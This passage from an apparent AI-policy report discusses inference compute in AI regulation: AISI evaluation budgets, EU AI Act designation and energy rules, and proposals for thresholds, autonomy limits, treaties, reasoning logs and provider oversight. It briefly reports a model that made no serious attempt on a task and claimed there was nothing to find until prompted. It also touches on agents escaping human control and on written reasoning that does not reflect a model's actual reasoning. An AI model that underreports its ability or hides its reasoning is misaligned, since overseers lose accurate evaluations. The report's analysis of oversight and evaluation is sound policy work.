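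Biologists disputed how much of a discovery this was. The enzyme was already known, and the agents flagged a repeating pattern around it that Anthropic said nobody had catalogued. Critics replied that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the same pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies learning from those conversations and says it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts.

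*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, some of the credit belongs to the people who chose where to look, and the case is weaker evidence of what 950 agents can do by themselves. If Mestre's team found the pattern earlier, that would make it less novel but also give more reason to think it is real. The HAWK result is stronger evidence of capability because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key.

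### Test scores at several budgets

Evaluators usually give a model a fixed number of tokens per task and report one score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested what this hides by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. When a model's context filled up, the system replaced older material with a summary so the model could keep working. Models could also submit more than one answer.

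The table gives the average gain from raising the typical budget to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest of them. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets grew by different amounts.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
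| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to rise by almost nothing, but the budget grew by little more than a third. The rate of improvement is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

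These curves somewhat overstate performance because they count a task as solved if any submission was right. A score can therefore never fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. They also ran a version that told the model after each submission whether it was correct, which is feedback that hackers often get but exam takers don't. This raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points.

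AISI also found some of the clearest effects of budget in hacking. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8 percent of the exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a longer simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed all 32 steps with less than 30 million tokens. Two of the five models levelled off on that test, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

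AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget because newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a low cap can also make progress look slower than it is.

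AISI explained in May 2026 that it used the lower cap because, without it, models succeeded so often that their time horizons were impossible to calculate. The cap keeps results comparable across models, which helps in tracking a trend, but it is the wrong setting for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

The HAWK project used far more tokens than AISI's largest budgets allow. AISI counts every token an agent handles, including material it rereads, so its budgets should be compared with the estimate of 25 billion tokens for HAWK. That is 10,000 times the 2.5-million cap and 250 times the 100 million tokens AISI has allowed on its longer simulated attacks. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and going from 100 million to 25 billion takes about eight doublings. An evaluator who saw no progress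 on HAWK after 100 million tokens would have had little basis for saying what the model could do with 25 billion.

A bad set-up can waste a big inference budget, as with the harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. In the AES project, the model at first made no serious attempt at the problem and reported that there was nothing to find. It began looking for new ideas only after a researcher wrote that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. An evaluator who kept the original instructions could have recorded a failure at almost any budget.

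Testing every task at HAWK's scale isn't feasible. Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises, at $100,000 an attempt, would cost $35.5 million for one model. This cost limits any rule that requires tests at several budgets. Evaluators will have to save the largest budgets for a few tasks, or learn to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which AISI lists as an open question.

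The price of a large attempt is falling. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. With the same number of tokens and the same discount for cached input, the HAWK project would now cost about $32,000. An evaluator who keeps the token cap fixed while prices fall is testing for an attacker with a shrinking budget.

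## EU rules on energy and number of users: when total use matters

Some harms add up across users, just as emissions do. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice about a medicine once in every 100,000 exchanges. That would happen about once every ten days at 10,000 exchanges a day, and about 1,000 times a day at 100 million. Because the model is the same in both cases, training compute is the wrong measure for harms like this, and the reasoning from carbon accounting does carry over.

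A flaw can also spread through the companies that build on a model. Suppose ten insurers screen applicants with ten different models, and each model wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, independently of the others. The chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is one in 10^20. If all ten use the same model and it repeats its mistakes, the chance is 1 percent. Each insurer's error rate is 1 percent in both cases, so none of them would see the difference in its own records.

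The attack on HAWK was different because it took only one successful project. Some harms depend on both a model's capability and its total use. Mass fraud, for instance, takes a model good enough to deceive people and enough inference to contact many of them.

### Designation under Annex XIII

EU law already takes the number of users into account. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained below the 10^25 threshold if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those that define systemic risk. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists seven criteria for that decision. Five describe the model: its parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results.

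The other two criteria concern the model's use. The Commission must consider whether the model "has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". It must presume such an impact once the provider has made the model available "to at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". It must also consider "the number of registered end-users", for which the annex gives no figure.

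Read literally, the business test depends on how many registered businesses have access to a model, not on how much they use it. A cloud company with 10,000 registered European business customers might meet the test by adding a model to its catalogue, even if hardly anyone ran the model. A freely downloadable model could have far more users and never meet the test, because people can download and run it without registering.

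The presumption also covers only the model's impact on the market. The Commission must still assess the criteria as a whole before it designates a model, according to *Recital 111* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site.

It's unclear whether reach alone would be enough for designation. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the Commission can legally take reach into account. Recital 111 supports this by mentioning a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions reach only as one way such a risk can have a large effect. According to a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the link to the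 most advanced capabilities is the core of the definition. The provider of a popular but mediocre model would therefore have a decent case for challenging a designation in court.

The question is still theoretical, because as of early December 2026 the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII, on reach or any other ground. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list appears to be public. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission has put off work on the criteria for designation. The delay may matter less than it seems, because some of the most popular models are above 10^25 FLOP anyway. Designation by reach would mainly add smaller models that many people use.

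### Counting the users

The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the study on reach in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts. It doesn't represent the Commission's position. Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on bias, a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that misleads people about climate change. Millions of slanted answers could shift what a society believes, even though a single one hardly matters.

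A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to cause these harms. Röttger and colleagues think that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so they expect the harms to be less severe than the worst misuse of a very capable model. But they think the harms are almost certainly happening already, because so many people use these models. Most of the harm comes from ordinary use, so testing what a malicious user could do won't find most of it.

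The study's judgement about catastrophes seems right for slanted answers, but it's less certain for a security flaw that would let an attacker take over every agent built on the same model. The study leaves that question open because it excludes the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance.

Röttger and colleagues would measure reach by having companies report monthly how many people sent each model more than some minimum number of requests. Any company that offers a model to users would have to report, whether or not it developed the model. It would count registered users where it has them and internet addresses where it doesn't. It would also count customers who connect their own software to the model, but those customers would report the users of their own apps. The authority would add up the figures for each model. This would count some people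 twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

They suggest two cut-offs. The first, at some thousands of users, would require a company to report, and they expect it to cover hundreds of companies. The second, at millions of users, is where a model's reach would start to count towards systemic risk. They don't give exact numbers because nobody has the data, and they propose collecting reports for several months before setting them. They also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

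Röttger and colleagues reject the easier alternatives, such as download counts and surveys. Download counts don't show how many people use a model in a given month, or how many of them are in the EU. Surveys fail because people know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model it is running.

Their definition, however, covers only people who interact with a model directly, because counting everyone who sees its output would include practically every internet user. The rejected insurance applicants never used the model, so they wouldn't count. The ten insurers might be counted as ten customers or as a few thousand employees. For a flaw like that, the number of decisions made with the model would be a better measure than the number of users.

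It's also doubtful that designation would help much. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with a draft of the Code of Practice and found that all four risks the draft singled out came from frontier capabilities. Some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little about bias. Others are general enough to be useful, and a provider could include bias tests in its risk reports. Mätzler describes a channel that the AI Office has opened for reports from companies that build on other companies' models. This channel may be a more practical way to address shared flaws.

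### What providers must document about energy

The Act's environmental duties don't depend on the 10^25 threshold. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computational resources it used. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt if they meet certain conditions and their models don't pose systemic risk.

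Annex XI sets out what the documentation must contain, and the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for it. The form's energy section covers both training and inference, but providers report energy use, in megawatt-hours (MWh), only for training. For inference, they report only a "benchmarked amount of computation" in FLOP. The Green Software Foundation incorrectly describes the form as requiring energy consumption during inference.

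There's a reasonable case for using FLOP here, because the energy an answer takes depends on the chips and how busy they are, and another company may be running the model. But a benchmark figure doesn't show how much people use the model. The form's example is 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP, which would be about 2.5 million tokens from the reference model. The entry would be the same whether the model served a million tokens a day or 100 billion.

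The form records the energy used to train a model but omits the energy used to serve it, which is large for a popular model. If an Nvidia H100 draws a kilowatt including cooling, as in earlier examples, and runs at half its peak speed in training and a tenth in service, training the reference model would take about 5,100 MWh. Serving 100 billion tokens a day would take about 56 MWh daily, or 20,500 MWh a year, and would exceed the training total after three months.

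Even the training figure is loosely defined, because the entry doesn't specify whether to include fine-tuning or abandoned runs. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B used 7,571 kWh, about 15 percent of the 51,686 kWh used for the original training. A provider that can't get the necessary data from its hardware supplier may enter "N/A".

The public doesn't automatically see any of this. Providers give the energy figures to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, and those authorities must keep them confidential. Companies that build on the model don't receive them. The Code does encourage providers to consider publishing what they document.

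The Commission could fix some of these problems by adopting an official method for measuring energy. Nemko's *EU targets AI energy consumption transparency* reports that an EU consultation covered data from both training and inference. But in February 2026, Bertuzzi reported on an internal document that also listed the energy method among the work to postpone. If no official method exists, the form lets providers describe their own, in a recommended 100 words.

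The EU's environmental rules therefore share much of the threshold's focus on training. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) finds the same pattern across eleven jurisdictions, and that most rules apply to data centres rather than models. It argues that reasoning models and AI web search have a much higher cumulative impact than earlier systems, and calls for mandatory disclosure of each model's inference consumption.

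The criticism is fair, but rules for data centres have the advantage of counting the electricity used for inference, and which model used it makes no difference to the climate. Figures for each model matter more to customers choosing between models, or to anyone who wants to know why electricity use is rising.

Energy also appears in Annex XIII, but only as another way to estimate training compute. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* lists energy consumption among the factors that can lead to systemic-risk status, while the Green Software Foundation says it isn't a standalone criterion. Both readings are defensible because the Commission may consider the energy used in training, but the annex doesn't mention energy used for inference.

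The law firm White & Case also thinks the rule gives providers an incentive to save energy. That incentive is weak because the presumption depends on FLOP, which more efficient chips don't reduce.

### More compute per task means fewer tasks

The more inference each task needs, the fewer users a fixed number of chips can serve. Ord starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task needs 100 times more inference, those chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks, which is equivalent to the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly.

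In general, a group of chips that can perform F operations a day, on tasks that take c operations each, completes F/c tasks. Chips that serve 100 billion tokens a day from the reference model perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which they could divide in very different ways:

| Tokens per task | FLOP per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 million |
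| 10 million | 2 × 10^18 | 10,000 |
| 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 25 |

The last row is the flat-price estimate for the HAWK project. All four rows have the same total compute, and roughly the same emissions if the chips are equally efficient. In the first row, that compute could expose much of Europe to a biased model, while in the last it could support 25 serious research projects a day.

Ord sees some benefit in this. If a new model needs heavy inference to perform well, its developer can't deploy it everywhere at launch, and the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Governments and safety researchers could then study such systems before they changed much. But the limit applies only to a fixed stock of chips. Ord also says that leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4, enough to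 offset a hundredfold increase in compute per task.

The trade-off also gives little protection against misuse, because nobody has to scale up inference for every task. In the example, a company could run a project of HAWK's size every four days on 1 percent of the chips and keep the other 99 percent for ordinary customers. Ord makes a related point about stolen parameters. They are worth less to a thief who wants to run a large business, because the thief still has to pay for inference. But a thief who needs only a few answers about chemical or biological weapons can afford the inference, and heavy inference increases the number of models good enough to steal for that purpose.

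### Which measure for which harm

Energy use, together with the carbon intensity of the grid, is the right measure for emissions, but it would be a bad measure of how many people use a service. Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt for Gemini. If a service had a fall that large while its traffic stayed steady, its electricity use would drop by about 97 percent, and a regulator who inferred the number of users from electricity would wrongly conclude that it had lost 97 percent of them.

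Counting users helps measure harm from slanted or misleading answers, and counting tasks helps measure harm from mistakes that affect people who never use the model. Neither count is a good measure of emissions, because one customer's agent can use more electricity than thousands of people's short questions.

To assess dangerous abilities, regulators need to test what a model can do with as much inference as a determined user could afford. Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider evaluations of a model, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. Ord suggests basing thresholds on such tests, assuming large inference budgets, and thinks the EU could adopt these thresholds under the current Act. The tests would not measure how widely a model is used, so a model with only a hundred users could fail a test that a model with a hundred million users passes.

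## Proposals for bringing inference into the rules

Researchers have proposed many ways to bring inference into AI regulation, from counting it directly to regulating companies instead of models. The proposals differ in what they count and who would have to do the work.

| Proposal | What it counts | Who reports | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference threshold | FLOP or tokens per task | Whoever runs the model | Heavy inference on one problem | Nobody can say where a task ends |
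| Limit on autonomy | Actions without human approval | Developer or deployer | Long unsupervised operation | Slower, less useful agents |
| Lower training threshold for reasoning models | Training FLOP | Developer | Small models that catch up through inference | Many more models in scope |
| Treaty with bans | Training FLOP | Governments | Dangerous models existing at all | An end to most frontier development |
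| Declared budgets, with tests to match | Tokens per call and test scores | Provider | Tests that use too little inference | Expensive testing |
| Reasoning logs | The model's written reasoning | Provider | Reasoning that auditors can't see | Privacy, and a lot of text |
| Capability trigger | Test results | Developer or evaluator | Compute that doesn't match ability | Developers gain by not looking |
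| Company trigger | Research spending | Company | Capable models below the threshold | Smaller companies escape |
| Oversight through compute providers | Tokens and customer accounts | Cloud and model-hosting companies | Heavy use that regulators can't see | Surveillance of users |

### A threshold on inference

The simplest idea is to add a threshold for inference alongside the one for training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that people disagree about whether compute thresholds should cover inference.

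A threshold on total serving compute would mostly identify popular models, so the threshold would have to apply to inference compute per task. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that a per-task threshold would not be enough for advanced agents.

Scaling laws for inference are much weaker than those for training. Researchers have studied only some of the ways to use inference, and the gains depend heavily on the task and the model. In AISI's tests, ten times the tokens added nearly 12 points on advanced mathematics and almost nothing on medical conversations. FLOP is also an uneven measure, because some developers design models to use less compute per token. A limit of 10^18 FLOP per task would allow the reference model 5 million tokens, but a model with 20 billion active parameters could use 25 million.

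Several parties may also run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about each other. Suppose each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a dangerous shortcut. If a thousand people each run the agent once, the chance that at least one run finds it is 63 percent, though nobody has used an unusual amount of inference. This risk does add up across users, as emissions do. But a regulator measuring the model's total inference couldn't tell those thousand runs from the rest of its traffic.

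It's also unclear what counts as a single run. An agent might spend a billion tokens compiling a library of attack methods, and another agent might use that library a week later with only 10,000 tokens. Under a rule that counted only the second run's tokens, the task would be classified as small.

Osogami's remaining objection concerns agents that keep learning. An agent may search at length for a good sequence of steps, then fine-tune its model to produce the whole sequence at once. The agent will need little inference next time, and the earlier search has in effect become training.

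The objections about parallel use and single runs are the hardest to answer, because better research could improve scaling laws but wouldn't settle where a task begins and ends.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers or deployers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may act alone, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. The regulator could allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

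Nobody could test every sequence, though, because even 20 possible actions produce about ten trillion sequences of ten actions. The evidence would have to come from a sample. The limit would also do little to restrict heavy inference. Osogami suggests that regulators might ignore steps with negligible outside effects, such as generating tokens, so an agent could reason for a billion tokens and then take one action. Osogami also has no solution for agents that work together by chance, a problem close to one of the objections to an inference threshold.

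The proposal addresses Osogami's main worry, agents escaping human control, but it does less to stop a criminal who willingly approves every step an agent takes.

### Lower training thresholds

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, for example 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Developers would report training compute as they do now, and regulators wouldn't need to know how anyone uses the model. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be covered by the lower threshold.

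Ord himself objects that this makes the rule more complex and less clear-cut. Regulators would have to define which kind of post-training counts. The lower threshold may also apply to nearly every new frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that basically all frontier companies had copied the approach of OpenAI's o1 by July 2025.

It would also reach well beyond the largest companies. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which many start-ups can afford. Crossing the threshold would be a heavy burden for them if it brought the EU's full duties, but not if they only had to send the regulator a short notice and some test results.

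The right lower threshold depends on how much extra inference people can use productively. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 630 times its usual inference to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. If regulators expected people to use only 100 times as much productively, the lower threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just above DeepSeek-R1's training compute. Ruiloba Portilla lists how much extra inference to allow for as an open question.

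Another proposal is to count more of what goes into training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a rule that counts only the end-to-end training run or leaves out discarded branches. It recommends counting the teacher models used in distillation and cites the European Commission in support, although the Commission's July 2025 guidelines leave the parent model's training out of the total. Counting teacher models would also bring under the rule small models that learned very little from a large one.

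### A treaty that bans large training runs

A much stricter proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three thresholds:

| Training compute | Applies to | Rule |
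|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, mainly of models older than the treaty | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |

Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to give the treaty's technical body a compute estimate and access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

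The treaty would address inference by stopping training early enough that models stay safe however people run them. Scher and colleagues leave inference mostly unrestricted because controlling it "would require more invasive measures". They accept that governments would also have to control inference if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through it.

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and that exception matters more now than when the draft was written in November 2025. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If governments signed the treaty today, people could also keep using models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and the training bans would not limit how much inference those models could be used for.

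Ruiloba Portilla's study tested these thresholds and concluded that inference scaling weakens them but doesn't completely break them. Scher and colleagues are themselves less sure about the future. They describe inference scaling as an early sign that developers may come to need less training compute, and say that a method that made much better use of inference could endanger the treaty with little warning.

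They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks through inspections, and creating powers that governments could abuse. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these would weaken a fixed compute limit every year. They see no political will for it at present. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept these drawbacks, but they are far too great if the aim is only to choose which models to test.

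*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four set thresholds, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and two would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. A speed limit could in principle apply to inference as well as training, but it would have to be far lower to affect a project like the HAWK attack. By the flat-price estimate for the reference model, the attack averaged about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second over 60 hours, or about 1/2,700 of the 10^19 limit.

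### Declared budgets, matching tests and reasoning logs

Caparelli Piochi, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes three changes focused on how providers deploy models. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget anyone can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous capabilities at the highest budget they deploy. For high-risk uses, they would also log the model's full reasoning and let auditors see it on request.

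None of these changes needs a research breakthrough, and Caparelli Piochi suggests adding them to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes. Signed technical specifications and detailed logs would let auditors check the declared budgets.

Testing at the highest deployed budget is the most useful of the three proposals. It addresses a failure AISI has measured, in which a model that seems limited at 2.5 million tokens can do much more at 50 million. Under the Code, evaluators are already supposed to match the effort of likely attackers, but it would be easier to check whether they had used a specific budget.

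However, a budget per call is a poor guide to what an agent can do. If a provider declares 50,000 tokens per call, a customer can still use the 4 billion tokens estimated for HAWK by making 80,000 calls. A provider that sells a finished agent could declare a budget for the whole task, but one that sells access to a model has no such maximum to declare, because its customers build their own agents. Evaluators would instead have to estimate how much an attacker could spend, which might be $100,000 on a single attempt.

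A rule in the Code's safety chapter would probably miss models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, which are the subject of Caparelli Piochi's first objection to the current rules. The transparency form would be a better place for the declaration, because it also covers general-purpose models below the threshold and already includes a benchmark amount of inference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because their developers can't limit how much inference people use or find out afterwards. Caparelli Piochi would have them disclose the budget in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users, but this wouldn't restrain anyone. The card would be more useful if it gave test scores at several budgets, so that readers could see whether the scores were still rising at the largest one.

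Reasoning logs would help auditors find out why a model did something harmful. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its answer, which Caparelli Piochi treats as an open problem. Developers would therefore also have to disclose training methods that make the written reasoning less faithful. If HAWK's 4 billion tokens were all written reasoning, someone reading 300 words a minute would need almost 20 years without a break, so auditors would have to use another model to search the logs. Some logs would also contain users' private information.

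These proposals don't cover distillation, for which Caparelli Piochi suggests a separate duty to disclose which models a developer learned from.

### Capability tests as the trigger

A law could ignore compute and apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. It then wouldn't matter whether the ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or long reasoning, as long as the tests allowed enough inference. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

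Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this kind of trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. That would be especially harmful while the public depends on the same companies for much of what it knows about the risks. They also think experts disagree too much about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They are open to a trigger for clearly dangerous abilities but would write it cautiously.

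The point about measurement is stronger for deception than for hacking, where evaluators can count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes. The point about incentives is harder to address. A law could require developers to run the tests whatever the results, but it would then need another way to decide which developers must test. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, after a simpler filter has selected the models or companies.

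### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company as that filter. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

A company could report its spending from its accounts. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether failed runs or synthetic data count towards a particular model, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if training compute included all the compute such a model used in operation, the threshold would stop distinguishing capable models from weaker ones.

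The main advantage of a company rule is that its duties could cover all of a company's models. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, but probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A company rule could cover it, along with models for internal use and systems that run hundreds of small models in parallel. It could also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm.

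One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the tests for common control in banking. With so few companies at the frontier, attempts to evade the rule would also be obvious.

They are more concerned that the rule would miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, $1 billion would pay for about 140 training runs at the EU's threshold, so a company could train several such models and stay well below the trigger. The rule would also miss a company that builds hacking agents on other developers' models, however much inference it uses, unless it spends heavily on developing its own models.

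Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed rule, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP makes the whole company subject to regulation. This would partly solve the problem with the Claude models, because if Anthropic has trained one model above that threshold, the duties could cover its smaller models too.

Lawfare describes another company-based idea, which it says is being actively considered inside the US executive branch. All frontier developers would be subject to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law. They could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could probably update testing budgets faster than a state legislature can amend a statute. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

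### Oversight through compute providers

Companies that run models for customers already have much of the information regulators would want about inference. They count tokens for billing and know who pays, and they can also suspend accounts. Ansari reviews twenty ways to use this information and control, including records of each request, limits on how fast a customer can use a model, and cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

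Ansari rates fifteen of them as deployable now, two as two to three years away, two as needing substantial research, and one as speculative. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, and Ansari warns that it may not be reliable enough for regulation. The speculative one, monitoring the energy and cost of each request, is the measurement closest to carbon accounting, but no provider in the review offers energy figures for individual requests.

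Ansari is right that the EU sets no threshold for the inference people use on their own tasks. But the review's broader claim that existing training-compute regimes do not address inference is too strong for the EU. The EU has a rule on private synthetic data, and its Code of Practice mentions inference compute as a trigger for evaluations.

Almost all of these methods depend on providers cooperating. In Ansari's analysis, thirteen of the twenty are adequate against users with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines. Someone who can fine-tune a model may also remove the safeguards built into it, although outside controls such as account suspension can still work.

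The other main drawback is the loss of privacy. A provider could report every customer who uses billions of tokens within a few days, but heavy use is often legitimate. According to Ansari, one of Anthropic's standard customer tiers allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute, which would be 36 billion in 60 hours, more than the highest estimate for the HAWK project. The provider would have to look at what the customer is doing to tell dangerous work from ordinary work. Ansari considers this closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and says it's unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data-protection regulation would allow it. A customer could also divide a project among several providers, so that none of them saw all of it.

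Ansari considers anti-money-laundering rules the closest existing model. Banks check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and regulators adjust the reporting thresholds over time. But Ansari thinks these rules withstand cross-border evasion only because governments built international bodies to coordinate them.

When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no provider can report the usage. Ansari's fallback is to control the chips, but even strict controls would still allow a lot of inference. The MIRI treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP on those chips would take two years at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the same chips could process HAWK's estimated 4 billion tokens with the reference model in about six days.
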